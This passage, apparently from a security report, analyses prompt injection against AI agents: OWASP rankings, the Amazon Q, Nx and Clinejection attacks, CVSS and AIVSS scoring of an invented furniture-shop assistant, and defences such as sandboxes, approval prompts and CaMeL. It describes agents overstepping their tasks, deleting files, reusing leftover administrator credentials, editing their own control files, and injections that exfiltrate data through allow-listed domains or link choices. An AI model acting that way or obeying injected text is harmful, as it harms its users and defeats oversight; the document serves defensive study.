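Excessive agency's move in the ranking is probably the most informative, because the votes and the incidents independently support it. In OWASP's announcement of the list, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgement and the record agree most clearly on this entry. By 2026 many more companies had agents, which attackers can manipulate into deleting files or sending email, beyond the embarrassment that a manipulated chatbot can cause its owner.

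Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it leaves an organisation less secure. His objection is weaker against OWASP's definition of excessive agency, which covers only functions, permissions and autonomy beyond what the task needs. An agent whose task is to repair software needs write access to that software, so that access is not excessive, though access to the payroll database would be.

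Unbounded consumption rose four places and excessive agency three, although Invicti and Superblocks both call excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list. Unbounded consumption covers attacks and accidents that run up enormous computing costs. A single request to an agent can set off hundreds of operations, including long chains of reasoning, calls to other services and retries of failed steps. It isn't clear why the entry rose. Mend.io attributes the rise to practitioners' input, while Superblocks attributes it to incidents.

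Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the practitioners' vote but near the top in the incident record, and it ended up two places higher on the list than before. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that reports a nonexistent vulnerability, which an on-call engineer might then spend three hours looking for. The error would be more serious if an agent with access to a live system acted on the false report. Some readers may wonder why the engineer's case counts as a security risk, since it involves no attack.

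The votes and the incident record were far apart for both misinformation and prompt injection. OWASP's leads concluded that voters had underestimated misinformation and that the record understated prompt injection. Each conclusion is reasonable by itself, but together they mean that a disagreement could raise an entry more easily than lower it. One could similarly argue that the record overstates misinformation because wrong answers are so easy to notice.

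Improper output handling matters most for code execution, because it covers programs like the shop's calculator that run whatever the model writes. It fell from fifth to tenth, but that doesn't mean such programs have become safe. OWASP widened the entry to include terminals that interpret control characters and programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output. Patel attributes the fall to everything above it becoming more urgent. That explanation is incomplete, because hidden context exposure and vector weaknesses each fell one place and still overtook it. Perhaps some cases moved to excessive agency. When a coding agent runs a harmful command, that category fits better than a failure to check the output, because the agent's developers gave it a shell on purpose.

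The contents of the prompt injection entry have changed too. According to Invicti, it now includes instructions hidden in images and sound, and injections that persist in an agent's memory. So although the entry has ranked first three times in a row, it covered somewhat different things each time.

### A second list for agents

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. It ranks goal hijacking first and unexpected code execution fifth. The LLM list covers models used as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that act on their own with tools and memory.

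Most attacks on coding agents fall under the agentic list. The geopy attack, for example, redirected the agent's security review and then ran the attackers' program, so it counts as both goal hijacking and unexpected code execution. This division is clearer than the LLM list's because it separates how an attack gets in from what it does. Prompt injection's first place on the LLM list therefore doesn't show how OWASP ranks prompt injection that leads to RCE.

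The boundary between the lists is unclear, and SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with OWASP, notes that the risks increasingly overlap. Superblocks assigns an application to the agentic list when the model calls tools, holds memory and acts independently. The shop's ticket agent meets part of that description as soon as it gets `set_priority`. But excessive agency, which mostly concerns models with tools, is third on the LLM list. Mend.io advises companies to ignore the titles and ask whether each component can call tools, whether it remembers anything between sessions, and what it can write to. Those questions help with an inventory but not with combining the two rankings.

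### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most of the attacks on coding agents described so far were researchers' demonstrations. OWASP also publishes quarterly round-ups of incidents and disclosures, but it doesn't present these selections as complete (the one for the second quarter of 2026 has six cases), so they can't replace a count. Individual attacks can still show how much an injection contributed, and three attacks on programmers' tools are useful because the injection played a different part in each.

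In July 2025, an outsider used an Amazon build-system access token that had too many permissions to get code into the public repository of the Amazon Q extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. Amazon then shipped the code to users in version 1.84.0. The code was supposed to start Amazon's command-line agent with an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that no customer had lost anything.

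The press widely described this as a prompt injection, and the text was meant to turn an agent against its user. But the attacker had already put ordinary code into an extension with nearly a million installations, and could have deleted files without a model's help. The attacker may have chosen an instruction in English because a scanner that searches for known malicious code is less likely to recognise it. No damage has been documented, and the token was the flaw that made the attack possible.

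The August 2025 attack on Nx, a build tool that programmers download millions of times a week, did a great deal of harm. One of the project's automated workflows pasted the title of a proposed change into a shell script, so the server would run commands that an attacker wrote in the title. This is plain command injection, with no language model involved. The attackers used it to steal the token for publishing Nx, then released versions with a malicious installation script.

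On each victim's machine, the script collected passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and uploaded them to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for the command-line agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with approval prompts switched off and instructed it to search the machine for files worth stealing. Some of the agents refused. Security companies found more than a thousand valid GitHub tokens among the stolen data, and attackers later used such tokens to make thousands of private repositories public.

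In the Nx attack, then, code execution came before the prompt, and the agents only extended a search that the script was already carrying out. Most of the damage would have been the same if all the agents had refused. A database could reasonably tag Nx as prompt injection because attackers gave hostile instructions to a model, but citing the stolen tokens as damage from prompt injection overstates its role.

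The attack known as Clinejection, in early 2026, reversed the order. Cline is an open-source coding agent, and its developers used another agent, built on Claude, to sort the issues that people opened on GitHub. The workflow put each issue's title into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could write a title that got the agent to install a package from the attacker's repository. The package's installation script would run on the build server, and from there the attacker could tamper with stored files that the release process later used and steal the tokens for publishing Cline.

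Khan published his findings on 9 February after trying to reach the developers. They quickly removed the workflow but did not revoke every token that could have leaked. On 17 February, someone used one of the unrevoked tokens to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent, on the user's machine. About 4,000 people or automated systems downloaded it in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

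If the token was stolen by the route Khan described, as seems likely, a sentence in an issue title led to unrequested software on thousands of machines. In that case, prompt injection led to code execution first on Cline's server and then on the users' computers. OpenClaw isn't malicious, and there are no reports of stolen data, so the documented harm is modest. But the attacker could have used the same access to install something much worse.

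Reports of criminals using AI often involve attacks other than prompt injection. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes one of the most significant cases in an OWASP incident report, a breach of Mexican government agencies that exposed roughly 150 GB of sensitive data, including tax data. The attackers used tools such as Claude and ChatGPT to explore their targets and develop ways in. They instructed the models directly as users, so this was an AI-assisted break-in. If they had to get around the models' refusals, that was a jailbreak. The case belongs in a record of harm involving AI, but it should not be counted as a prompt injection against an LLM application.

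## Why code execution is treated as the more serious outcome

Security teams usually treat a prompt injection that runs an attacker's code as worse than one that changes an answer, even though the model makes the same mistake in both cases. The argument for this ordering has five premises:

1. Running code lets the attacker do anything the process can do, including things for which the developer supplied no tool.
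2. The code inherits the files and credentials of the process.
3. It can stay on the machine after the conversation ends.
4. It works even if nobody reads or believes the model's answer.
5. It can spread to other machines through stolen keys and published software.

All five are true of an agent with a shell on a programmer's laptop. But most are also true of some attacks that run no code, and some are not true of code running in a well-isolated container.

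### One sentence and three assistants

Suppose a furniture shop's customer complains about a cracked table and adds a sentence asking any software that reads the complaint to give the ticket top priority and run a program from the customer's website. The shop has three versions of its ticket assistant, and in each one the model follows these instructions as far as it can.

The first version only displays a summary, so no code runs. The model writes "high" and perhaps mentions the program, whose address appears as plain text on an employee's screen. The employee may deal with the ticket too early.

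The second version also calculates how many days the customer has waited. The model writes a Python expression for this, and the application passes it to `eval`. When the injected sentence is in the context window, the model writes an expression that downloads and starts the customer's program. The program runs on the shop's server with the web application's permissions, which include access to the database password.

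In the third version, an agent has a shell on the employee's laptop and runs the program with the employee's permissions. If the download fails, the agent can read the error message and try another way, whereas the version with `eval` normally allows only one try per summary.

A Python expression can start shell commands, so permissions limit the harm in the same way in the second and third versions. A shell makes the attack easier and more reliable, but the `eval` version may well be more dangerous if the server holds every customer's address and the laptop holds very little.

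### Actions without a tool

The developer of the display version can list everything an injection could do, because it could only change words on a screen. The list for an agent with `get_ticket` and `set_priority` is a little longer. Nobody could write a complete list for the shell version, where an injection could do things like copy the customer database, encrypt the disk or search the office network for other machines.

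Code execution lets an attacker do more things, but those things are not necessarily more harmful. A hijacked agent that can pay invoices could cost a shop more in one tool call than an attacker's program running on a machine with nothing valuable on it.

The distinction between foreign code and legitimate commands is also less clear than it sounds. OWASP's draft guide to scoring the risks of agents describes an agent that is supposed to clear a cache but deletes the machine's root folder instead. OWASP separates this from malicious code execution because the agent only issues valid commands that it has permission to run, but the owner loses the same files in both cases.

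### Files and credentials

Among the files that an attacker's program can read, a single access key may matter more than thousands of others. CVSS ratings allow for this. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1*, the specification for a widely used version of the standard, a flaw that exposes only part of the restricted information can still get the highest confidentiality rating if that part is, for example, an administrator's password. (FIRST is the US non-profit that owns CVSS.)

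But credentials can also leak without code execution. Some developers put passwords in the system prompt, and an injection may get the model to repeat them. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 entry on hidden context rates such exposures from informational to critical, with the critical cases including those that lead to remote code execution. Blocking only the code execution in those cases still leaves the attacker with the password.

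An agent can also misuse credentials that the attacker never sees. In another OWASP scenario, an agent keeps an administrator's credentials from an earlier session and uses them to perform privileged actions. Code execution would also let the attacker copy those credentials. An attacker who only influences the agent can use its access only while the agent is running and following the attacker's instructions, but an attacker with a copied key can use it from anywhere until someone revokes it.

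### After the conversation ends

Code can install a program that starts whenever the user logs in, as in the attack on Semantic Kernel through the Windows Startup folder. Closing the chat or replacing the model doesn't remove that program.

Injected text can persist too, in an agent's memory or in documents it searches. OWASP describes a hypothetical attacker who spends weeks adding harmless-looking preferences to a marketing agent's long-term memory, such as which websites to treat as good sources. When the attacker then asks for a promotional post, the agent publishes one with malicious links. Codex's AGENTS.md flaw showed that a single injection could affect later tasks in a real product.

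Stored text has an effect only when a model reads and follows it, so a more resistant model may ignore it, and the owner can delete it. A program no longer depends on the model once it has started.

Cleaning up is also harder after code execution. The shop can correct a ticket's priority if an injection changes it. But if an attacker's program ran on a laptop for a week, the shop may not know what it did, so the careful response is to reinstall the machine and replace every key that was on it, even if the attacker did nothing further. If the program instead ran in a container that the application destroys after each task, it can't persist unless it first reaches something outside the container.

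### Nobody has to believe anything

A shopper can doubt a glowing camera review, and an employee can notice that a ticket about a scratch has top priority. The shell version of the assistant differs from the display version because it can run a program that encrypts files whether or not anyone believes the assistant's output.

In code execution, as in other automated systems, a model's output can do harm without persuading a person. If a shop's refund program pays out when the model writes "confirmed", a false confirmation can release money before any human reads it. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the leaders of OWASP's list now call misinformation a "system-level failure" because model output can authorise actions and coordinate other agents.

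Attacks that run code may also depend on people. In the shell version, an employee has to ask for the summary, and many agents ask for approval before they run a command. An attacker might need an employee to click "Allow", and whether the employee does so also depends on what they believe, in this case about the command rather than the complaint.

### Other machines

There is some evidence for spread, but not much. Clinejection, which ended in about 4,000 downloads, probably began with a prompt injection. The Nx attack was more harmful, but it began with ordinary command injection.

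Greshake and colleagues suggested with their email worm that an injection can in principle spread as text. Such a worm can grow even when most copies fail. For example, if each hijacked assistant emailed 50 others and one in ten obeyed, every victim would lead to five more, though these numbers are invented. OWASP describes a slower kind of spread in which one warehouse agent falsely reports a shortage and a planning agent sends it stock from other warehouses, creating real shortages there.

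Each of these steps requires another model to accept the text. A stolen publishing token doesn't, because users' machines install the altered update like any other. So the premise is strong for a build server that can publish software, but weak for the ticket agent on the employee's laptop, unless the laptop has keys to something other people trust.

### Scoring the display and shell versions

CVSS turns this comparison into numbers. The base score in version 3.1 adds two parts, one for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and one for the damage. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the same formula as FIRST. If the damage stays within the same security boundary, it is

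$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \bigl[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\bigr]$$

$$\text{Base score} = \text{the sum, rounded up to one decimal place, at most } 10.$$

(If the impact is zero, so is the score.) An analyst chooses a word for each letter, and FIRST assigns a number to each word:

| Metric | Display version | Shell version |
|---|---|---|
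| Attack vector, $AV$ | Network, 0.85 | Network, 0.85 |
| Attack complexity, $AC$ | Low, 0.77 | Low, 0.77 |
| Privileges required, $PR$ | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| User interaction, $UI$ | Required, 0.62 | Required, 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, $C$ | None, 0 | High, 0.56 |
| Integrity, $I$ | Low, 0.22 | High, 0.56 |
| Availability, $A$ | None, 0 | High, 0.56 |

The complaint arrives through a public web form, so the attack vector is the network and the customer needs no account on the shop's system. User interaction is "required" because an employee has to ask for the summary. Exploitability is therefore the same for both:

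$$8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.62 \approx 2.835.$$

In the display version the customer can alter part of a summary but can't read anything or stop the assistant from working, which is a limited loss of integrity:

$$6.42 \times \bigl[1-(1)(0.78)(1)\bigr] \approx 1.412, \qquad 1.412 + 2.835 = 4.247 \rightarrow 4.3.$$

In the shell version the customer can read, change and disable everything that the employee's account can:

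$$6.42 \times \bigl[1-(0.44)^3\bigr] \approx 5.873, \qquad 5.873 + 2.835 = 8.708 \rightarrow 8.8.$$

The shell version scores high and the other version scores medium. Their exploitability is identical, so the whole difference comes from impact, which is about four times as large for the shell version.

Small changes in the set-up change both scores. If the assistant summarised every complaint as soon as it arrived, no employee would need to take part, and the scores would be 5.3 and 9.8, the higher of which matches the score for LangChain's calculator. For a coding agent that opens a malicious project folder, an analyst might choose "local" instead of "network", because FIRST uses that value when an attacker tricks someone into opening a malicious document. Full loss with user interaction would then score 7.8, so two analysts can agree on everything an attack does and still differ by a whole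 point.

The formula behind the scores of 4.3 and 8.8 comes from expert judgement, so the gap between them isn't further evidence that code execution is worse. FIRST explains that a working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores matched those groups to within half a point. The scores therefore reflect, in a consistent form, the opinion that full loss of control is very serious, but they don't test that opinion.

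The formula also has no term for code execution. Code execution gets a high score because it usually compromises confidentiality, integrity and availability at once, so an attack that causes similar harm by other means gets a similar score.

### A critical leak and an empty sandbox

EchoLeak ran none of the attacker's code, yet Microsoft gave it a critical score of 9.3. The National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores can be reproduced with the CVSS formula, which gives 7.5 for a total loss of confidentiality with no user interaction and no other damage.

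To get 9.3, an analyst can add a limited loss of integrity and decide that the damage crosses a security boundary, which CVSS calls a change of scope. Writing $S$ for the expression in square brackets above, the impact is then

$$7.52\,(S - 0.029) - 3.25\,(S - 0.02)^{15},$$

and the analyst multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08 before rounding. With high confidentiality loss and low integrity loss, $S$ is 0.657 and the result is 9.3. On these choices, a leak across a boundary scores higher than the shell on the employee's laptop.

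Code can also run where there is nothing to steal. Base scores can't show this well, because they assume the reasonable worst case among all the places where people use a product. FIRST therefore lets organisations calculate an environmental score for their own systems. In its example, a service normally runs with administrator rights, and a company that runs it with fewer rights can lower the impact ratings.

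Suppose the shop moves the agent's shell to an isolated container that holds one complaint, has no passwords or network connection, and is deleted after each summary. The injected program has nothing worth reading, so the confidentiality loss is "none". It can still falsify the summary and crash the container, so the shop rates the losses of integrity and availability as "low". The environmental score is then 5.4.

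If an assistant can read an employee's whole mailbox, an injection can make it send the contents to an attacker when the employee asks a question. Confidentiality is lost completely, but nothing else is affected. This attack scores 6.5 on CVSS, even though it runs none of the attacker's code. If the company rates confidentiality as especially important for the mailbox, the CVSS formula multiplies the confidentiality value by 1.5 and the score rises to 8.3.

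The objection is right about such systems. But organisations usually publish only base scores, and somebody who compares the agent's 8.8 with the mailbox's 6.5 will fix the agent first, when the mailbox should come first.

### What a CVSS score can't express

A base score describes a flaw as if an exploit either works or doesn't. "Low" attack complexity means the attacker can expect "repeatable success", which fits `eval` on a public website but fits poorly for an injection that a model follows once in a hundred attempts. Rating the injection "high" complexity, the category for attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control, would lower the score of the display version to 3.1 and the shell version to 7.5.

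CVSS rates attack complexity as either "low" or "high", with no other values. A model that follows injected instructions in 40 percent of attempts and one that follows them in 0.04 percent could both be rated "high", although an attacker would succeed a thousand times as often against the first. This is partly deliberate, since CVSS measures severity and leaves likelihood to be assessed separately. The omission matters less for ordinary software, where an attack usually works once the conditions are right.

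The scoring suits biased decisions even less well. A résumé containing an injected prompt might move a weak candidate into the top three. An analyst could call this a limited loss of integrity, which again scores 4.3 if a recruiter has to start the ranking. The score would be the same whether the tool ranks ten applicants a year or a million.

The score doesn't include the harm to the person who loses the interview. FIRST defines a high loss of integrity by its consequences for the affected component, meaning the software, hardware or network resource. CVSS explicitly excludes the number of customers, financial losses and "life or property threatened". A model that recommends thalidomide to a pregnant patient could therefore score lower than one that exposes a server's files. FIRST tells organisations to consider such factors separately, so people who use the score as a complete measure of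 risk are partly at fault.

### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is an attempt to fill some of these gaps. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. This version starts with a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do.

The analyst rates ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. They are autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, random variation in behaviour, opacity, lasting memory, changing identities, interaction with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. With $B$ for the CVSS score and $F$ for the sum of the ten ratings, OWASP's formula is

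$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[B + (10-B)\,\frac{F}{10}\,T\right] M.$$

$T$ is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. $M$ is 1 with weak protection, 0.83 with partial protection and 0.67 with strong, tested protection.

The starting score has to come from CVSS 4.0, which rates damage to the attacked system and damage to connected systems separately. OWASP warns against using version 3.1 scores, so the 4.3 and 8.8 above can't go into the formula. Its own invented scenarios, all with $T = 0.97$ and $M = 1$, show the effect:

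| Scenario | Does the attacker's code run on the agent's system? | CVSS 4.0 | Sum of ratings | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An injected agent infects internal systems with its coding tools | Yes | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| A malicious library takes over the agent's machine | Yes | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| An agent acts with an administrator's leftover credentials | No | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| False data makes an agent shut off a city's water | No | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
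| An insider poisons the documents that a PR agent searches | No | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |

For the poisoned documents, the calculation is $5.8 + 4.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.97 \approx 8.86$. Code execution still ranks first, but its lead over the poisoned documents shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.0, and the leftover credentials now score the same as the malicious library. The gaps shrink because the formula adds part of the difference between each score and 10, which raises low scores most. OWASP also tells analysts to ignore differences within a severity band, and under that rule the water plant and both cases of code execution are equally critical.

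This scoring method suits agents better than CVSS alone because it accounts for the great harm an agent can do with tools it already has. If most of a score comes from the ten ratings, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the original flaw.

But the formula doesn't solve the problem of random behaviour. OWASP writes that agents require a shift from exploitability to probability, yet the calculation includes no attack success rate. Random variation only raises the score, which makes some sense because unpredictable agents are harder to test. However, a model that rarely follows injections doesn't get a lower score for it unless the analyst counts its resistance as a form of protection.

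The equal weights are also hard to defend. An agent with all ten features at full strength gets at least 9.7 for any flaw with a working demonstration, even a trivial one. And the ratings leave plenty of room for judgement. OWASP gives the PR agent the maximum rating for self-modification because its document collection was poisoned, though an employee did this and the agent only read the result. Rating it zero would lower the final score to 8.4.

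Strong protection can lower a score by at most a third. OWASP's first scenario would still get 6.6 in the best possible sandbox, which seems too high if the sandbox is empty. OWASP calls the lower limit of 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience.

None of the ten features concerns biased decisions or people outside the system. Harm to the residents in the water scenario affects the score only because a shutdown counts as a loss of availability. If a résumé screener treated applicants unfairly without failing or leaking anything, that unfairness would not affect the score.

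The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for a related problem, jailbreaks that help people carry out cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale gives up to three points each for the capability gained, the range of uses, the ease of deployment and the ease of discovery. It measures the gain against what attackers can already get elsewhere, so a jailbreak's grade may fall as freely available models improve. The scale does account for likelihood, but it is meant for models that help an attacker, so the shop's hijacked assistant would need a different one.

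### Small harms that nobody notices

The most difficult objection is that biased answers may do more harm in total because there are so many of them, even if one case of code execution is far worse than one biased answer.

Suppose a break-in costs a company 500,000 euros and a lost interview costs an applicant 500 euros on average (both figures are invented). A thousand lost interviews then do as much harm as one break-in. In the hireEZ data, roughly one résumé in 1,400 contained hidden instructions. If every such instruction worked and deprived one other applicant of an interview, a screening system would need to process 1.4 million résumés to cause a thousand lost interviews. A large recruiting service could process that many. If only one instruction in ten worked, it would take 14 million.

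The result of the calculation also depends heavily on guesses, because nobody knows the costs or the share of hidden instructions that work. Most break-ins may cost little and a few may be ruinous, so an average over a few known incidents could be badly wrong in either direction.

Misinformation ranks near the top of OWASP's incident record, which gives the objection some support. But that category includes errors that involved no attacker, so it doesn't show how often injections cause biased answers.

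Code execution is also easier to detect than a biased ranking, which makes their harms harder to compare. It often leaves traces such as new files, unfamiliar processes or unusual network connections, and a company that finds them will investigate. A biased ranking looks like any other ranking, so the harm can continue for years without being counted.

### When the usual order holds

Code execution is the more serious outcome of a single successful attack if the process that runs the code can reach more valuable data or systems than the application's own tools and displays can. This is normally true on a programmer's laptop and almost always true on a build server that can publish software. It is also true of the shop's three assistants, because the display version can reach a screen, while the other two can reach a server or an employee's files.

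Code execution may not be the more serious outcome if the process running the code can reach very little, or if the application can already do a lot without running code. An assistant with access to a mailbox, or an agent with unrestricted access to payments or a water supply, can do more harm than a shell in an empty container. In such cases, a security team should compare what each system can read, change and contact.

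Code execution can also be the less serious outcome when harm is totaled over a year. A company whose agents run code only in disposable containers, but whose screening software decides on a million job applications, may have more to fear from skewed applicant rankings than from code execution. It would have to test the rankings regularly with planted résumés, because it could not detect the problem from a CVSS score or an absence of complaints.

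## Limiting what a successful injection can do

In the 2026 edition of its list, as quoted by Invicti, OWASP tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the system so that nothing important breaks when the model follows an attacker's instructions. According to Infosecurity Magazine, that means restricting what the model may do and what its output can reach. OWASP gave similar advice in 2023, when it wrote that no foolproof prevention exists inside the model and listed restricted privileges and human approval as its first two remedies. Developers have since learned much more about how those remedies fail.

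Training and filters are meant to stop the model from following injected instructions. OWASP's advice covers the steps between the model's output and code execution, where a developer can block an attack without knowing how the attacker will word it.

### A fixed format for the output

The shop's ticket assistant rates each complaint as low, normal or high. If the program behind it accepts only those three words, an injection can at worst produce a wrong rating. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends fixed formats for agents in general. Software can enforce a format while the model writes by ruling out every next token that would break it. Or the program can check the finished output and have the model try again if the format is wrong.

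But anything that doesn't fit the format is lost. In one of the paper's examples, a medical chatbot records a patient's symptoms in a form without free text, which works only if the form has a place for every symptom that matters.

A format also doesn't control how the program uses the values, as the hotel search in Semantic Kernel showed. The program must never evaluate a field as code, and it should trust a free-text field no more than an unformatted answer.

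### Fewer and narrower tools

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs. OWASP applies it to agents by recommending fewer tools, fewer functions in each tool and fewer permissions. For example, the `find` command can execute code on the files it finds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would replace it with a tool that only searches, so that no filter is needed to catch harmful options.

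A common rule is to give an agent no more access than its user has. This stops a malicious user from reading other people's data through the agent, but it does little against indirect injection, where the attacker wants the user's own mailbox. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. Access also has to fit the task. For example, a booking assistant looking for a free hour needs the times of appointments but not their descriptions, so its calendar tool can leave the descriptions out. That protects private details and removes a place where a stranger could hide an instruction.

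Limiting an agent's tools requires someone to predict which ones it will need, and a later task may need others. Tools that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an agent limited to finding and moving files could still move confidential ones to a public network drive.

### A sandbox with nothing worth stealing

If an agent has to run code, the developer can run that code in a container that holds no credentials and has only the network connections it needs. For an assistant that analyses a database with Python, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think users lose nothing by this. An attacker may still learn something from the database through the answers and charts, since those have to leave the container.

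A coding agent is harder to restrict because it has to download packages and sometimes log in to other services. Willison (2026) recommends that any keys it can access belong to test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little.

Network access is often the weak point. Developers may permit only a list of approved domains, but Willison's blog describes several cases in which an attacker could use an address on the list:

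- Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, could contact Anthropic's own servers. An injection that included the attacker's access key could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account there.
- Google's coding tool Antigravity permitted, by default, a public service that records incoming requests for anyone who sets up an address on it.
- Salesforce's agent could load images from a domain whose registration had expired, so the researchers registered it themselves.

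A stricter rule protected Anthropic's ordinary Claude chat. Its web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened, so the model couldn't attach private data to an address and visit it. Ayush Paul got around this rule by building a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet. The model spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by choosing links. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it opened.

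In June 2026, OpenAI began offering a more general restriction, ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that an injection can still distort an answer. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends the mode for people at elevated risk and says users lose some functionality. Willison likes the design because it doesn't rely on a model to filter outgoing requests, but he infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's normal settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker.

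### Settings the agent cannot change

A sandbox or an approval step is unreliable if the agent can change the files that control it, as agents in Copilot and Cursor could. The remedy is to keep these files where the operating system denies the agent write access, preferably outside the project folder. Developers then have to make some changes by hand and find every file that needs protection, including those that belong to other tools.

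Users loosen the settings too. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of active command-line users had by June written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic says 5 percent allow any command and another 43 percent allow an interpreter such as Python, which is practically the same thing. (It isn't quite clear whether these are shares of all users or of those with a rule.) Administrators can set the default permission mode for a whole organisation, which at least takes that choice away from users in a hurry.

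### How often people read what they approve

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Once per session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

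The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier stopped alone.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had less to lose than developers normally do because they weren't working on their own projects. But other studies point in the same direction. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approve at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, though that may only mean that heavy users hear of more incidents.

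*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When the agent overstepped its task, a person had usually approved the action explicitly. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either having users approve each action or leaving the review to a model.

Even an attentive user may not learn much from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). An approval prompt shows the command but not its effects, so someone who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever that script contains.

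Approval may work better for a few large decisions than for many small ones. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans but 3 percent of its individual permission requests, although many of the rejected plans were presumably unsuitable rather than dangerous. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools make consequential actions easier to review and show whether the user can undo them. They also advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

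Replacing the human reviewer with a classifier avoids fatigue, but a classifier, like a filter, may miss attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time without it, or two attempts in 2,160 if those were the same three models. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex is more informative, since automatic review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 percent.

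Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but doubts it can stop every attack. A malicious package could describe its own download tool as a normal step before running the tests, much like the recommended security script in the geopy attack. He would rather find ways to run agents with no harmful tools or data within reach.

### CaMeL, step by step

Developers can also keep outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model has tools and reads only the user's request, while the quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers as variables, which the privileged model can use by name without seeing their contents.

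Suppose an employee of the furniture shop asks an agent to email the list of open orders to the address in the carrier's latest message. The privileged model might write this plan, using invented functions:

```
message = latest_email("carrier")
address = quarantined_model("find the address", message)
orders = get_open_orders()
send_email(address, orders)
```

An attacker who forges a message from the carrier can't add a step to the plan, because the plan already exists when the agent opens the message. But the attacker can put their own address in the message, and the agent will send the orders there.

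CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, addresses this by keeping track of where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal for extending it, describes the design, which works like this:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, executes the plan and makes the tool calls.
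3. When the plan needs something from an outside text, the quarantined model extracts it. The interpreter stores the result as a variable, and no instruction in it can reach the privileged model.
4. Each value carries a record of its sources and of who may read it. These records are the capabilities in the name.
5. Before every tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their records, and either allows or denies the call.

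The shop's policy could let the agent send orders only to people who are permitted to read them. The forged address belongs to none of these people, so the policy blocks the call. No wording in the message can change this decision, because a model doesn't make it.

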